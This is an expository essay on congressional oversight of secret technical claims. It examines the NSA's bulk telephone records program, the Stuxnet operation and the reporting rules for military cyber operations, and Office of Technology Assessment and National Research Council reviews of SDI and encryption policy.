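It is unclear how innocent the errors were. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported no evidence of bad faith and blamed the program's technical complexity and vast scope. But the NSA's lawyers had approved the use of unapproved numbers on the alert list, and the agency defended this by saying it used similar procedures in its other collection. If so, Walton wrote, the root of the problem was the NSA's decision to treat these records like any others, although the court had allowed it to have them only under special rules, and not a misunderstanding about a word. Both views may be partly right, since a large organization can fall back on its usual procedures without anybody intending to deceive a judge. The difference matters little in practice to a legislator, because in either case the description was false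 and the people giving it could not be relied on to notice.

### What Congress could learn from the law

Section 215's expiration date gave Congress its own opportunities to examine the program. Congress postponed that date twice while the NSA was collecting the records, without changing the section's text. Some argued that Congress had approved the program by renewing the law. Courts sometimes presume that legislators who reenact a law accept its settled interpretation.

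The argument is only as good as the legislators' knowledge of what they were renewing, and they could not have got that knowledge from the statute. The Board compared the text with the NSA's practice and found almost no resemblance:

| What Section 215 allowed | What the program did |
|---|---|
| The FBI could obtain records. | The NSA received them. |
| The records had to be relevant to an investigation. | The companies supplied nearly all their records, with no link to any specific investigation when the NSA collected them. |
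| A business turned over records that it already had. | The companies delivered new records every day. |

The program depended on a secret interpretation of Section 215. The law requires the government to give the intelligence and judiciary committees any FISA court opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the surveillance statute. But according to the Board, no judge wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the bulk collection of telephone records until August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and almost three months after the Guardian article. When the government first applied in 2006, it relied heavily on a 2004 opinion about internet records, which concerned a different part of the law. Before August 2013, a committee member who asked for the court's reasoning on the telephone program would have found no written opinion explaining it.

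The Board therefore rejected the argument from renewal. The New York Times' *Watchdog Report Says N.S.A. Program Is Illegal and Should End* (2014) quotes the Board calling the idea "both unsupported by legal precedent and unacceptable as a matter of democratic accountability". The Board thought the government should have said publicly, before the votes, that it was using Section 215 to collect records in bulk.

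Defenders of secrecy reasonably worry that a public debate over telephone records might lead terrorists to stop using telephones. The Board responded by separating the interpretation of the law from operational details. Officials could keep secret which numbers they searched and which companies took part, while the public learned what kind of collection the law allowed. Some risk would remain, but Congress would benefit greatly, because members could discuss the interpretation with outside lawyers and engineers, and the few who attend secret briefings would not have to work out its implications alone.

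A week after the Guardian article, thirteen senators from both parties asked the Board to investigate and publish its findings, because they thought a public debate on the NSA's programs was "long overdue". The next month Representative Nancy Pelosi, whom officials had been briefing on the NSA's surveillance since October 2001, also asked the Board to examine how the FISA court worked.

### What the searches produced

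The government had always defended the program by claiming that it was effective. In December 2008 the NSA told the court that the records were "vital" to its counterterrorism work and that keeping an archive of them was the only effective way to track certain terrorist groups continuously. Two months later, with the program in trouble, it told Walton that it had sent the FBI 275 reports, which identified 2,549 telephone numbers associated with its targets, and that the FBI had opened three preliminary investigations as a result.

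Walton was not impressed by these figures. The first two measure how much the NSA sent to the FBI, not what the FBI achieved with it. He said that merely opening an investigation, as the FBI had done three times, "does not seem particularly significant", though finding an unknown terrorist inside the United States would be immensely valuable. The program had run under court orders for nearly three years, and he wanted the government to explain, with an affidavit from the FBI director, why the program's value justified keeping huge quantities of Americans' records.

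But Walton did not stop the collection in the meantime, and one reason he gave was the government's repeated statements that it was vital. A claim that no one outside the agencies had properly tested therefore helped keep the program going. If he had ended the collection and the claim was true, people might have died, and he had no independent way to check. The leaders of Congress faced much the same problem at the White House in March 2004.

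The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could have examined the claim then if it had been functioning. It had no members between January 2008 and August 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office a week before the Guardian article appeared. Once it had a chairman and a request from Congress, it completed its study in about seven months.

The Board used roughly the method that a cleared adviser to Congress would need. Members and staff received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies, and watched a demonstration of the system at the NSA. They read classified court opinions, inspector general reports and documents about the program's effectiveness, and examined a handful of investigations in detail. They also held two public meetings, one with a panel of technology experts. Before publishing, the Board sent the intelligence agencies the factual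 parts of its analysis of effectiveness, but not its conclusions, so that they could correct errors or add missing cases. The Board is therefore unlikely to have overlooked the best examples of the program's effectiveness, since the agencies had a strong incentive to supply them and, by the Board's account, cooperated fully.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. It also knew of no case in which the program had directly helped to discover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. In seven years, the program had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the Board saw reason to think the FBI might have found him anyway.

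Whether the program was effective depends on what would have happened without it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that the program supplied extra leads about the contacts of suspects whom investigators already knew, but that these leads largely duplicated what the FBI was collecting by its own methods. An official could truthfully have told Congress that the program had contributed to many investigations, and a member would have needed the FBI's files to discover how little it had added.

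### Value without a foiled plot

The New York Times reported that Elisebeth Collins Cook, a member of the Board, objected to judging the program only by whether it had stopped an attack so far. She argued that it also helped investigators "triage" threats and gave them "peace of mind" when they discovered a terrorism suspect abroad and the records showed no contacts in the United States.

The words "so far" are a better defense than they may appear, because serious plots are rare and even a useful program could go years without a success. If the records were decisive in one case per decade on average, and such cases occurred at random, the chance of seeing none in seven years would be about 50 percent. So although a record of zero is good evidence that the program was not regularly stopping attacks, it is weak evidence that it never would stop one.

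However, this defense applies equally well to almost any surveillance program, including a useless one. To tell a useful program from a useless one, a legislator needs evidence other than foiled plots, such as proof that the searches regularly find important contacts the FBI would miss. The Board also looked for that evidence and mostly found that the searches duplicated the FBI's own work.

Peace of mind is also a technical claim, because a search that finds no American contacts is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed. The records came from only some telephone companies, and at least one of those had to supply only part of its records. Technicians could also remove numbers with very heavy traffic before the analysts began. A suspect who used email, or a telephone company outside the program, might not appear in the records. It is hard to tell how much confidence an empty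 result deserves without knowing what share of calls the database covered and how often it missed contacts that investigators later found by other means.

The Board accepted that quickly ruling out an American connection was useful, since investigators have limited time. The majority doubted that this benefit justified collecting everyone's records, because by definition it arose in cases where there was no threat to the United States. Legislators who accepted every factual finding in the study could still disagree about how much privacy to give up for faster triage, which is not a technical question. But they would be debating the program's actual benefits, which members who knew only that it was "vital" could not do.

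A separate panel that President Barack Obama had appointed reached a similar conclusion in December 2013. It found that the program "was not essential to preventing attacks", as quoted by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. The USA Freedom Act of 2015 ended the bulk collection and replaced it with a narrower program, in which the companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to an approved number. About six years after the Snowden disclosures, as that law neared expiration, Cato argued that the telephone records had still never stopped a terrorist attack on the United States. The authority for the narrower program lapsed in March 2020.

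## Offensive cyber operations since Stuxnet

The telephone records program ran for so long that investigators could eventually check officials' claims about it. Overseers have less evidence for judging an offensive cyber operation, in which a government breaks into someone else's computers to disrupt or damage them. The target is abroad, the attackers may rewrite the code between attacks, and the most important facts may come out only if something goes wrong.

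Officials who want a legislator's support for an offensive cyber operation make four technical claims: that they have identified the right machines, that the code will do what they intend, that it will not spread to other computers, and that nobody will be able to trace or reuse it. The public record on Stuxnet, a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, is detailed enough to check all four.

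### What the planners tested

Most of the inside story comes from a New York Times reporter's interviews with American, European and Israeli officials who would not be named. According to *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012), the program, code-named Olympic Games, began in 2006 under President George W. Bush. It targeted the plant at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin at supersonic speeds. The computers that controlled the centrifuges were not connected to the internet.

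The attackers first got a small program called a beacon into those computers. Over several months it mapped how they controlled the centrifuges and sent the results back to the NSA, which then wrote the worm with an Israeli military unit. The Americans tested it on centrifuges of the same design, some of which Libya had given up in 2003. After several false starts, the worm made the machines change speed so suddenly that they broke apart. Near the end of Bush's term, officials spread the rubble of one centrifuge across a table in the White House Situation Room.

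This was good evidence for the first two claims, because the planners had a map of the target and had broken real machines. However, the people running the program also ran the tests, and they divided the work among several national laboratories so that even trusted nuclear workers would not figure out its purpose. As a result, few of the experts involved knew enough to object to the plan as a whole. A legislator looking at the rubble from the tests would have learned that the worm could destroy a centrifuge, but not how many it would destroy at Natanz or where else it might spread.

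### A thousand centrifuges

According to Sanger, Stuxnet temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of Iran's 5,000 working centrifuges in the summer of 2010. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, had already reached a similar number without any secret information. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than normal breakdowns would explain, and that Stuxnet might be the cause. According to the Christian Science Monitor, their evidence came from the quarterly reports of international nuclear inspectors, who counted 8,692 installed centrifuges in November 2009. By the following February, Iran had shut down about 1,000 of them.

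The two accounts give the same number of centrifuges, a thousand, but differ on what share of the plant's machines that was. In Sanger's account it was a fifth. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reports that the Institute counted 9,000 machines, which would make it about a ninth. Both could be right, since some installed centrifuges may not have been running.

The dates are harder to reconcile, and they matter more. Sanger puts the loss just after President Barack Obama decided to continue the attacks even though the worm had escaped, which makes the decision look justified. If the machines failed the previous winter, before he made that decision, their loss is not evidence that it was right. There may have been two losses of similar size, but a legislator who heard only the total would not have known to ask when the machines failed.

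It is unclear how many machines the worm broke. Sanger reports that when a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians would shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage, and that they removed some machines that had seemed to be working well. Six such groups contain 984 machines, so the figure of "nearly 1,000" may partly reflect Iran's reaction. The shutdowns and removals were also a success for the attackers, but they don't show that the code destroyed 1,000 machines.

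Officials disagreed about what this achieved. The Obama administration internally estimated the setback to Iran's program at 18 months to two years. Skeptics inside and outside the government noted that enrichment had steadily recovered. According to a passage quoted by the Iran Times, the Institute concluded that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge program in 2010 but had not slowed the growth of Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium. Its analysts also said the loss of centrifuges might still hurt Iran, which perhaps had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 of this type and, by their count, had already used up about 11,000.

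An estimate of 18 months depends on how fast Iran would have expanded without the attacks, which nobody could observe. Whether the program succeeded also depends on what officials had promised. One participant told Sanger that the original goal was only to "throw a little sand in the gears" and buy time, and the Americans also hoped to dissuade Israel from bombing the plant. The program may well have met those aims, but a member of Congress could have judged that only with a record of what officials had predicted at the start.

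### How the worm got out

In the summer of 2010, CIA director Leon Panetta and two other officials told Obama that the Stuxnet worm had escaped. They said an error in the code had let it spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later went online, the worm failed to detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One of the briefers thought the Israelis had modified the code but did not know whether Americans had taken part.

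Obama asked whether Stuxnet could do damage outside the Natanz plant and got hedged answers. "I don't think we have enough information," he told the group, but he ordered the attacks to continue. A congressional leader who asked the same question that week could hardly have got a better answer.

Stuxnet recorded the time and other details of each infection, which later allowed researchers at the security company Symantec to reconstruct much of the worm's path. MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) summarizes their findings. The researchers traced 12,000 infections to five organizations in Iran that the attackers had targeted between June 2009 and May 2010. By the end of September 2010, the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide, more than 60,000 of them in Iran.

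These dates fit poorly with what the briefers told Obama. Presumably no more than one of the five organizations ran the plant, so the worm was apparently spreading outside Natanz about a year before the escape. That would not be surprising, because the attackers relied on engineers and maintenance workers, some of them unwitting, to carry the early versions into the plant on thumb drives. Code that travels this way is likely to pass through computers outside the plant, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation that it would never leave the Natanz machines. An engineer advising a legislator would probably have noticed the problem from a description of the plan, without seeing the code.

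The tests on the Libyan centrifuges measured what the worm did to a centrifuge, so they could not have shown whether it would spread beyond its target. To test that, someone would have had to load the worm onto an ordinary laptop, connect the laptop to a network and watch what happened. They would have had to repeat the test for each new version, including any the Israelis had changed.

Stuxnet could infect a computer without damaging it. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) describes the worm as aimed at one specific industrial control system, and Sanger mentions no physical damage at other plants. The claim that the worm would not spread was wrong, but a more careful claim, that it would do little harm if it spread, seems to have been mostly right. Officials in a briefing could easily shift from one claim to the other.

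### Who could trace it

At first the Iranians did not realize they were under attack. The worm sent the control room signals that everything was normal, and Iran reportedly fired people over the failures. After the worm escaped, outside experts analyzed the code but, according to Sanger, reached no conclusions about who was responsible. Officials who took part in the program then described it to a reporter. The claim that nobody could trace the code therefore held up fairly well, but the secret came out in a way that no technical adviser could have predicted by studying the software.

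Once Stuxnet was on 100,000 computers, its creators could not take it back, and anyone with the skill could study it and try to reuse its code. Obama also worried that if the United States admitted to using cyberweapons, other countries, terrorists or hackers would use the admission to justify their own attacks. An engineer could estimate how much of the code another attacker might adapt, but could not determine whether a foreign government would treat the attack as a precedent.

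### What Congress knew

Sanger's article does not mention Congress. The best evidence of what the committee leaders heard is a remark by Senator Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee and so belonged to the Gang of Eight. In June 2012 she was reading the book from which Sanger had adapted the article, and she told a columnist that she had learned more from it "than I did as chairman of the intelligence committee". She called this "very disturbing", according to HeraldNet's *Feinstein's criticism of leaks bipartisan* (2012).

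Feinstein may still have been briefed, since the book also covers other secret operations and she did not say which parts were new to her. Her main complaint at the time was about the leak. In *Feinstein Statement on National Security Leaks* (2012), she said that such disclosures endangered American lives and that she had sent the president a classified letter about them. But a reporter with no security clearance or legal authority over the agencies had apparently learned more in 18 months of interviews than she had with both.

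Members outside that small group had even less information. On December 9, 2010, Kerr, Rollins and Theohary (2010) told Congress in *The Stuxnet Computer Worm*, a Congressional Research Service paper, that the worm appeared to target Iran but that its actual target, "if any", was unknown. By then Obama had been authorizing the attacks for nearly two years. Less than two weeks after the paper appeared, Albright and his colleagues published their estimate of the centrifuge losses. Public evidence was becoming good enough to check some of what officials might be saying in secret, but only if someone who had heard the briefing could discuss it with someone who understood the inspectors' reports, which restricted briefings make difficult.

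### Cyber operations missing from a report

The armed forces also conduct cyber operations, and the Pentagon answers for these mainly to a different set of committees. It sent Congress a quarterly report on clandestine military activities, but during discussions about creating Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, the Senate Armed Services Committee noticed that the report might be incomplete. In written questions to Michael Vickers, a senior Pentagon official awaiting confirmation to a higher post, the committee said that the department "may have failed to report certain cyber activities" that belonged in the report.

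Salon's *Senators say military cyber ops not reported* (2011), an Associated Press story, presented the unreported cyber operations as a failure to disclose. Vickers (2011) stopped short of admitting one. He wrote in his answers that he understood the law to require reports only on clandestine human intelligence, the work of spies. His predecessor had voluntarily added other activities. Vickers promised to review how the department reported cyber activities and said he intended to include them.

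If he was right about the law, the Pentagon could omit an entire kind of operation from its quarterly reports and still comply. The committee found the gap by chance while discussing something else, and even a member who read every report closely would have had no reason to suspect it.

### The reporting rules

In 2011 Congress authorized offensive military cyber operations, subject to the law of armed conflict and the War Powers Resolution. The legislators who negotiated the bill acknowledged that there was little precedent for what counted as a "traditional military activity" in cyberspace (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2011). This classification affects which legislators are told about an operation, because the covert action law exempts traditional military activities. Notices of military cyber operations go to the defense committees instead of the intelligence committees.

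Congress has since added several reporting rules for these operations. The briefing rule below is the version in *Quarterly cyber operations briefings* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 2013). The two notice rules appear in *Title 10—Armed Forces*, from the same publisher.

| Rule | What the committees receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly briefings, from 2013 | A briefing on all offensive and significant defensive military cyber operations | After each quarter |
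| Sensitive operations, from 2017 | Written notice of each operation that meets the legal definition | Within 48 hours afterward |
| Cyber weapons | Combined results of the reviews of whether each weapon is legal under international law | Quarterly |
| Use of an approved cyber weapon | Written notice | Within 48 hours afterward |

CounselStack's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations* shows that the 48-hour notification rule for sensitive operations was still in force in 2026. An operation generally counts as sensitive if it is rated medium or high for side effects, intelligence gained or lost, the chance of political retaliation, or the chance that the victim will detect it when detection is not intended. The secretary of defense can also choose to report other operations.

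These ratings are technical claims. Under the law, the retaliation rating comes from the operation's planning documents, and military planners presumably make the other ratings too. The committees are therefore least likely to receive a notice when the planners are confident that the code will not spread and that nobody will find it. Stuxnet's planners seem to have been confident of both. The law partly guards against this by also counting an operation as sensitive if its actual side effects are medium or high, but someone still has to discover those effects and rate them honestly.

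The rule would probably not have applied to Stuxnet, because it exempts covert actions. It also covers only operations meant to affect the target, so it might not cover a program like the beacon at Natanz, which only mapped the computers. Ali argued in *The Bloody Nose* (2019) that the rule would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare the way for a conventional attack. Congress rewrote the definition in 2021, but it still depends on the intended effect. If Ali is right, the committees may hear nothing while officials are working out whether they have the right target.

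Another exception covers enemies that the United States is openly fighting. American forces struck Venezuela and Iran in early 2026. Once the government had publicly acknowledged hostilities with either country, the 48-hour rule for sensitive operations would not have required notice of further cyberattacks on that country, though the quarterly briefings and the notice for cyber weapons might still have covered them. A cyberattack that opened such a campaign, before any announcement, would be more likely to require notice. But the Pentagon would have had two days to send it, and the raid that captured Maduro could have ended before the notice arrived.

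### The directive Congress could not see

In August 2018 President Donald Trump reportedly signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, a classified directive on offensive cyber operations. According to C4ISRNET's *Are Congress and the White House on a collision course in cyber* (2019), it replaced Obama-era rules and let the president delegate some decisions to the secretary of defense for particular missions. During Olympic Games, by contrast, Obama had received updates every few weeks and authorized each next step himself.

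Roll Call's *House demands to see Trump's cyberwarfare directive* (2019) reported that Congress wanted the directive largely to see how agencies were required to consult each other before an attack. The directive contained no claim that any weapon worked, but the consultation rules bear on technical claims because another agency may be the only body that questions the planners' estimates when no outsider reviews an operation beforehand.

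In February 2019 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee wrote to Trump that they had asked for the directive and not received it. A senior official replied that the administration kept Congress "appropriately informed of cyber operations, including by providing briefings and documents", according to a press report carried by SBYNews (2019). That may have been true, but it did not answer the complaint, because briefings on individual operations do not show who may approve future ones.

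That July the House voted to require the White House to hand over the directive. The measure passed by voice vote in a package of noncontroversial amendments, according to Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019), so few members seem to have thought the request unreasonable. The defense bill that Trump signed in December included a requirement to provide the directive, and members read it in early 2020. Representative Jim Langevin, who led the subcommittee responsible for cyber operations, said getting the documents had taken more than 17 months.

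After reading the White House memorandum on cyber policy, Langevin was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place", according to MeriTalk's *Congress Receives Long-Awaited Memorandum from White House on Cyber Policy*. A legislator can judge a rule about who must approve an operation by reading the rule, and it is hard to see what the White House protected by refusing to share the memorandum for 17 months. The Biden administration later began its own review of the memorandum, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*.

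The same defense bill required a written summary of all named military cyber operations from the previous year, but Langevin was still not satisfied and said he would keep pressing for "meaningful metrics for success" beyond the number of operations. Judge Walton had made much the same complaint about the NSA's figures on the telephone records program.

### Notices as tests

The rules are a clear improvement on briefing eight people privately. A written notice leaves a record that members can compare with later events. It also goes to whole committees. By Zegart's count, members of the armed services committees tend to serve much longer than those on the intelligence committees. A legislator on one of these committees is now much more likely to know that a military cyber operation took place.

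They have done much less to help anyone test the four claims. The 48-hour rule does not require any particular evidence in a notice. It leaves the procedures to the secretary of defense, who must submit them to the committees and give 14 days' warning of any change. A notice could report a medium rating for an operation's side effects without the analysis behind it. The reviews of cyber weapons assess whether a weapon is lawful, and the committees see only combined results.

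Notice after the fact also comes too late to stop a mistake. There are good reasons for the delay, since access to a foreign computer is easily lost and one leak may let the target shut the attackers out. The Pentagon's general counsel defended the 2018 directive as a way to conduct "time-sensitive" operations. Testing every attack in advance would be impractical for a committee.

A committee could test the planners' judgment by asking for the risk ratings they gave each operation beforehand and comparing them with what happened. The quarterly briefings are supposed to cover all offensive operations, including those with low ratings. If planners had rated 40 operations as unlikely to be detected and the victims detected ten of them, members would know how far to trust the next "low" rating without having to understand any code. The 48-hour notices alone would not be enough for this test,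 because they mostly leave out the operations that planners considered safe.

This would work only if somebody found out what happened. With Stuxnet, the worm's own records and the inspectors' visits to Natanz gave outsiders unusually good data. Most operations will have neither, and a victim who discovers an attack may say nothing. It would be better to test the claim that code will not spread before anyone proposes a mission for the weapon. The military already reviews the legality of its cyber weapons, and at the same stage it could have engineers who did not build a weapon try to make it escape from a closed network. They would need to repeat the test whenever someone changed the code, since by Sanger's account Stuxnet got out shortly after the attackers sent a new version into Natanz.

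## Missile defense and encryption claims checked by cleared scientists

The legislators who attended the surveillance briefings had no expert of their own in the room. But in two disputes of the 1980s and 1990s, over missile defense and encryption, scientists with security clearances who worked outside the sponsoring agency examined secret technical material and then published their conclusions. Because the policies were public, these scientists worked under much easier conditions than a restricted briefing allows. They had weeks or months, they could argue with each other, and any member of Congress could read the results.

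### Congress's own scientists

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. It closed the office in 1995, and some members have since proposed reviving it. Warner (1984), a critic of the office, gives a good description of how it worked in *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation. The office then had a permanent staff of about 145, about 100 of them scientists, engineers, physicians and lawyers, and a budget of about $15 million a year. Twelve legislators, split evenly between the chambers and the parties, supervised it.

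A full report took one to two years and cost about $500,000 on average. The staff asked committees what they needed to know, hired outside specialists, set up an advisory panel and sent drafts to as many as 100 reviewers, including the agencies concerned. The supervising board had to approve each full report before release. The office could publish shorter "background papers" without that approval, and one of these caused the worst dispute over its missile defense work.

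### A defense that has three minutes

On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced on television a research program with the "ultimate goal of eliminating the threat posed by strategic nuclear missiles". The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment commissioned a paper on its most novel part, weapons that would destroy Soviet missiles from space with lasers or particle beams. Ashton Carter, a former employee of the office who had become a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the paper.

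In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, Carter (1984) first had to work out what officials were claiming. The president had spoken of eliminating the threat, while his science adviser said the defense had to be very effective but not perfect. The head of the Pentagon's advanced research agency thought that stopping even half the missiles would make war less likely. Carter found no explicit technical standard for measuring the program's progress, so he assessed a near-perfect defense separately from a more modest one.

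The weapons would attack a missile while its engines were still burning, when it gives off a great deal of heat and is easier to damage than its warheads. Destroying it then can eliminate ten warheads at once. But a missile like the American MX burns for only about three minutes, climbing to about 200 kilometers. Studies for the Defense Department had found that a missile of about the same size could finish burning in less than a minute, below 90 kilometers, if it carried a payload 25 percent smaller. Against such a missile, the defense would lose at least two-thirds of its time, and the atmosphere would block some kinds of beam completely.

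Carter's case against a near-perfect defense therefore did not depend on whether a particular laser worked. The United States could not yet build the defense, which would probably be expensive, but the Soviet Union could build most of the countermeasures with existing technology, and they looked fairly cheap. Weapons that could hit a missile in flight would also be very good at hitting the defense's own satellites. Even a perfect defense against ballistic missiles would not stop bombers, cruise missiles or bombs in packing crates. Carter concluded that the prospect of a near-perfect defense was "so remote" that neither the public nor the government should plan around it. He did not reject a modest defense, but thought the decision to build one depended on its exact purpose, whether the technology could achieve it, and side effects such as a similar Soviet system.

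He had full access to classified information and to studies for the executive branch, but found he could describe the subject adequately without using any secrets. The weapons relied on well-known physics, which scientists had in many cases discussed for 20 years, and the plans were still too vague for classified details to matter. One of his sources on fast-burning missiles was an unclassified study by a contractor. He added that this would not be true of a weapon in engineering development, whose properties the government normally and understandably keeps secret.

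### The Pentagon's demand

Senator Larry Pressler released the paper on April 24, 1984, and the office's director, John Gibbons, read large parts of it to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the next day. On June 4, Deputy Secretary of Defense William Taft IV asked Gibbons to withdraw it. The Pentagon complained of "numerous errors" and "false conclusions". Gibbons sent the paper and the Pentagon's critiques to three outside experts: the physicist Charles Townes, the retired Air Force general Glenn Kent, and the former undersecretary of defense William Perry. They praised the paper and advised him not to withdraw it.

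Warner dismisses all three reviewers as unsympathetic to strategic defense, though he gives evidence only for Townes, who had publicly opposed the program. A better objection, which he misses, is that Carter had thanked Kent in the paper for his help, so at least one reviewer was judging work he had contributed to.

The critics had similar problems. Warner lists three groups that criticized the paper in detail, but does not describe any of the errors they found: a study team from the SDI program's own office, the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and the scientist Robert Jastrow with two colleagues. The American Physical Society's *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons* cites disagreement among scientists about these weapons as the reason the society convened its own study group. But most people who knew the secret work well had either taken part in it or already formed a view on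 it. A legislature that hires cleared advisers will often face this problem and cannot solve it just by asking for someone independent.

The paper's critics also accused Carter of leaking. He and Peter Sharfman, the manager of the office's security program, held higher clearances than almost anyone on the committees' staffs. Carter had spent three days at the Livermore weapons laboratory, where scientists briefed him on a secret X-ray laser. He and Sharfman showed a draft to an Army missile defense official, who warned them that it contained sensitive material belonging to two other offices. By Warner's account, they never asked either office to clear it. A Livermore scientist wrote to a senator that the paper disclosed ideas that had never appeared in the open literature.

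Nobody outside the government could check whether Carter had revealed a secret. The FBI said it could not investigate unless the office's board or one of the agencies asked it to. The Pentagon was reportedly reluctant to ask because doing so would have required it to identify the sensitive passages in public. Either way, an informal conversation with one Army official was a poor way to clear such a paper, and the office and the Pentagon began drafting a standard procedure afterward.

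Warner's other complaints deserve more attention than his attack on the three reviewers. The paper cost $29,700, which was $300 below the threshold for board approval. Newspapers and politicians took it for the office's official verdict, although the board had never reviewed it. The office's advisory council told Gibbons it was dissatisfied with the study. Warner proposed that the office publish an agency's comments alongside any study that used the agency's information, as Congress's audit office did. That would have helped legislators compare the errors the Pentagon alleged with what Carter had written.

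Senator Ted Stevens, the vice-chairman of the board, had warned Gibbons in March 1984 that taking on such partisan subjects might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the office. Congress closed the office 11 years later, though it is unclear how much the dispute contributed. Congress at first responded by ordering more work. The board had already requested a full assessment of missile defense, which the office finished in 1985 with Carter on its advisory panel. Congress then used a spending law for 1986 to require another study, on whether the defense could survive an attack by an enemy with comparable technology and whether anyone could write the software for it.

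### Software for a single battle

The Office of Technology Assessment gave Congress a classified answer in August 1987 and published most of it the following May as *SDI* (1988). By then the Pentagon had narrowed its claims. *SDI* records the missile defense program's position that neither the program nor President Reagan had ever promised a leakproof shield. The program now proposed to build the defense in three phases. The office estimated that the first phase, under optimistic assumptions about the schedule, might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the warheads in a full Soviet attack.

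Program officials replied that the percentage of warheads destroyed was the wrong measure, because the defense could choose which targets to protect. The office illustrated their point with an example in which 2,000 warheads attack 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each and the other half face three. The defense has 1,000 interceptors that never miss. If it fires them at random, it stops half the warheads and saves about 312 targets. If it first defends the targets that face only one warhead, it stops just as many warheads but saves 666 targets.

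The officials were right about the arithmetic, but the tactic works only if the sensors can tell a warhead from a decoy, and nobody had proved they could. If nine convincing decoys came with each warhead, the 1,000 interceptors could save only 100 targets. A legislator who heard only that the system would stop half of the warheads could not have told these results apart.

The office's finding about the software attracted the most attention. It concluded that there was a "significant probability", meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was needed. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary. The computers would have to track thousands of objects, choose among them and direct the weapons within minutes. Large software systems such as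 the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after years of use, during which engineers fixed the faults that users ran into. Engineers could not improve a missile defense this way because they could not try it in a nuclear war beforehand.

Program officials answered that they could test the software adequately, and that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without testing either as a complete system. The office thought Aegis and other existing systems differed too much from a full missile defense to serve as models. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* calls the finding one of the incorrect assertions made by the program's critics. The United States never built the system, so nobody could test either side's prediction.

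The office had expressed a judgment rather than a measured probability, and newspapers made it sound more certain than it was. A risk can be large enough to take seriously and still be well below 50 percent, but the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported in April 1988 that the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The newspaper's editorial *Catastrophic Failure* said there was a very good chance of such a failure.

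The Office of Technology Assessment also made a less dramatic finding that was perhaps more useful to a legislator. The program and its contractors had not seriously studied what would happen if both superpowers had similar defenses in space, where each might gain a great deal by attacking the other's first. Their analyses assumed that American technology would stay ahead. Congress had specifically asked about an enemy with comparable technology, so an honest official would have had to say that the program had not seriously studied the question.

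The office also explained what a member would have to believe to vote for the first phase before anyone had shown that the later phases would work. The member could expect scientists to solve the remaining problems, accept a defense that would weaken as Soviet missiles improved, or hope that the Soviet Union would agree to reduce its missiles. Legislators can debate these beliefs without training in physics.

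It is hard to tell how much the study influenced Congress. In its first four years the program received much less money than its sponsors wanted for the next stage of experiments, but legislators had many other reasons to limit spending.

### Three missing chapters

The published version omitted the last three chapters, which covered how an enemy might defeat or attack the defense. The program's staff had helped revise the entire text and agreed that none of it needed to be secret, but the Defense Department overruled them on those chapters. The office protested that the chapters contained no detail an enemy could use and that withholding them "stifles rational public debate". It printed the chapters' tables of contents and summarized their conclusions without the analysis.

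A reader of the public version could therefore learn that Soviet anti-satellite missiles would pose a serious threat to the defense, but not how the office had reached that view. Members of Congress had the classified version, but they could not show the missing chapters to an uncleared physicist. A member who doubted a conclusion could ask only people who already worked with the secrets.

### "If you knew what we knew"

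Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, usually a long secret number, can read it. For decades, governments were its main users. Officials restricted its export to make it harder for foreign adversaries to hide their communications, and they kept most of their reasoning classified. By the early 1990s, banks, software companies and ordinary computer users also wanted strong encryption, and many objected to the restrictions.

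According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), defenders of secret policies had a standard reply to such objections: "if you knew what we knew, you would agree with us". Bobby Inman, then deputy director of central intelligence, gave the best argument for this reply in 1982. He wrote that the specific reasons for protecting information are often more sensitive than the information, so publishing them would do the damage the government wants to prevent. He may well have been right in many instances, but his argument gives an outsider no way to tell a good secret reason from a bad one.

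In November 1993 Congress asked the National Research Council, the research arm of the national academies of science and engineering, to study encryption policy. The law directed the NSA to cooperate fully. The 16-member committee included Ann Caracristi, a retired NSA official; Martin Hellman, a Stanford professor; and people from industry and law. Thirteen members had clearances and received classified briefings, so they could test the standard reply that critics would change their minds if they knew the secrets.

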